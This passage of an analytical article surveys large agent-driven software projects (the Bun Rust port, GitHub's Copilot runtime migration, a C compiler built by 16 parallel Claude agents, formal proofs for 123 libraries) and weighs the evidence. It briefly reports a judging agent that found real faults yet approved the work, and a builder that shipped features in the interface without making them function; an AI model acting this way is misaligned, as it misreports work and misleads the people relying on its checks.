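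Once the process worked, it could run unattended. The first complete translation had about 16,000 compiler errors. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents worked on them from midnight until 11:30 a.m., while Sumner and his team got some sleep. The task suited an unattended run because the compiler listed every remaining error and the harness could assign them file by file.

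Passing the tests took most of the remaining time. Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks, is written in TypeScript, so it could test both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner merged the port after the suite passed on all six platforms with no tests removed or skipped.

By early July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, whereas Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive. One such check contained a call that Bun needed, so live updating of web pages broke for some users but worked in the developers' builds. A reviewer comparing the two files line by line could easily miss this fault.

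Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had set a storage size to 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value of 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit. Neither the reviews nor the test suite had caught the placeholder.

Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, but Sumner published the count only 55 days after the merge. In Foresight-SWE, the median time between a change and the repair of its fault was 88 days, so more may have surfaced since. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixed. In one test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6.

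GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. It replaced the program piece by piece, rather than all at once as Sumner had, and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that an interface between the two languages let old and new parts run together. The work went through 128 pull requests, which averaged more than 6,000 lines each if they contained all the new code. A person can't read that much closely in one sitting, so GitHub must have relied heavily on automated tests to check the code.

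Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. Engineer's Codex (2026) adds in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that this engineer had a team's support. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

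### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Unlike a port, which starts from a working program, the C compiler was written from scratch. But it had an unusually good substitute for a working program, because C compilers have existed for decades and there are large collections of tests for them.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, without a main agent. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, did the work in its own copy of the project, and merged its changes. A fresh session then began. Agents left progress notes for their successors. Some had standing roles, such as removing duplicated code or criticising the design.

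Running the agents in parallel worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve one of the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs. A reference program helped subagents check their work in the ProgramBench experiments, and here one also made it possible to divide the work.

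The finished compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, as well as programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, it couldn't produce compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it calls GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a program that can run, were still unreliable. Even with all its optimisations turned off, GCC produces more efficient programs than the new compiler does.

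Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests that blocked such changes, but he lists the same problem among the compiler's limitations. He tried hard to fix several of these limitations and didn't fully succeed, which suggests that more hours with the same model would have added little.

Carlini wrote no compiler code himself, but spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. He shortened the test output so it wouldn't fill their context, and added a quick mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running the full suite.

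Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the compiler's code. According to Willison, he was generally impressed and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation", the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce. That is a good result for two weeks of work, but it is also a reason not to treat the compiler as a replacement for GCC.

### Building without an original

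Most new software has no earlier version to copy and no existing test suite. Anthropic tried to make up for this with a judging agent in *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026). A planning agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, and a building agent wrote the program. The judging agent then used the program in a browser as a person would and reported what didn't work.

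The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a tool for making simple video games, once with a single agent and once with three. The single agent's tool looked right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents' tool had more features and its games were playable, although one level contained a wall too high to jump over. Nextpoint's *Article Review* reports that the single agent cost $9 and the three cost $200. The same money would have paid for 22 runs of the single agent, so we can't tell from this comparison whether separating the two roles caused the improvement.

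At first, the judging agent would find a real fault, reason that it didn't matter, and approve the work. Several times, the experimenter read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Khullar and colleagues found that a model rates a faulty patch more harshly outside the conversation that produced it. In this project, that separation alone was not enough, but it helped because a separate judge was easier to make strict than an agent judging its own work. Even with the rewritten instructions, the judge missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

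The experimenter then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and simplified the design so that the judge checked the work only after the builder had finished. The task was to build a music production program for the browser. The builder worked coherently for over two hours. The judge then reported that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and in the next round that the record button didn't record anything. Both were central features that the builder had included in the interface but not made to work. The experimenter concluded that a judge is worth its cost only on work that the model can't yet do reliably by itself, and that Opus 4.6 could do more by itself than the earlier model.

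The finished program could play a short song but was far from professional quality. Claude can't hear, so the judge couldn't tell whether the music was good.

Hickey had no original program to check Jas against, but he could compare versions of it with each other. He had Claude build Jas five times, in different languages and frameworks, from one shared specification of about 23,000 lines. Where the versions behaved differently, either one of them had a bug or the specification was unclear. When a user dragged a colour's saturation down to zero and back up, two versions turned the colour red, while two others restored the original hue. Hickey noticed this within the first hour of testing the colour panel by hand and made the specification more precise.

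In a similar case involving printing colours, three of the four desktop versions lost the user's colour, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong behaviour. Comparing the versions revealed the disagreement, but Hickey had to decide which behaviour was right. He estimates that a second version exposes most gaps in a specification, and that a third exposes most of the rest.

Testing the versions by hand for those comparisons became the largest remaining demand on Hickey's time. The five versions had about 4,600 automated tests, but someone still had to click through each version, and the colour panel alone had 98 scenarios to try. Hickey roughly estimated that the whole project took 120 to 160 hours, based on when he saved his changes.

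Two more records suggest that agents may not need a ready-made check. OpenAI reports that three engineers used Codex to build an internal product from an empty repository. After five months, it had about a million lines of code and about 1,500 merged pull requests. This shows that agents can keep extending their own code for months with people directing them, but these counts don't measure how well the product works.

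The other record is a case study by Joel Abenhaim (2026), which Abdo and Brom summarise. An agent reorganised part of a commercial program of 717,725 lines, with no test suite and no person reading the code. It checked its work against a frozen specification instead. Over 31 rounds, it fixed 201 defects before anyone ran the program. The agent evidently found many of its own mistakes, but this was a single project, and we can't tell from the number fixed how many remained.

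### Proofs for 123 libraries

A formal proof is the strictest outside signal available. A program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so neither the agent's confidence nor its reading of the code affects the result. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years on the proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel.

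In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote the proofs, and in some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found, because the security properties could not be proved while the code was faulty.

Each proof covers only what it states. The proof for one RISC-V library shows that certain single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the library computes the right results or that it is safe in multithreaded programs. Someone still has to decide which property to prove, which is a form of the oracle problem.

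### What the successes have in common

The two ports, the compiler and the proofs all had a strong check in place before the agents started. Gergely draws a similar lesson from Bun, saying that anyone who wants to repeat it needs an extremely thorough test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will turn out.

A strong check is not enough, though. Most of the comparable jobs in SWE-Marathon came with visible tests, yet even the best agents failed in at least 70% of their runs. Those agents had at most ten hours and no human help. Carlini's agents had two weeks, and Sumner spent most of 11 days reading agent output and adjusting the process. The large projects are therefore evidence about agents whose process an expert keeps repairing, and weaker evidence about agents that a user leaves to do the same job alone.

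A strong check isn't strictly necessary either. Jas, the music program and OpenAI's product were built without one, but people either did much of the checking themselves or ended up with software whose correctness is hard to judge from the published record.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub sell the tools they describe, Meta evaluated its own system, and Hickey wrote about his own program. Abdo and Brom audited a workflow that they had designed and that only they used, and they had Claude Code analyse logs it had written. Abdo and Brom still reported many unflattering results, as did Carlini.

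Outsiders have confirmed some specific claims. Lattner reviewed the compiler's code. Willison searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet public. This supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code had already switched to the Rust version of Bun. Neither check measures how often the software fails in use.

Failed projects are much harder to find, because a company has little reason to write about a port it abandoned after spending $100,000. Abdo and Brom avoided this bias by reporting every piece of work they had started with the final version of their workflow. By the end of October, five of the nine pieces were complete, two had stopped partway and two were still under way, one of them with 21 of its 202 tasks done. Outsiders would learn more about reliability from a list like this covering all of a company's large agent projects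 than from another success story.
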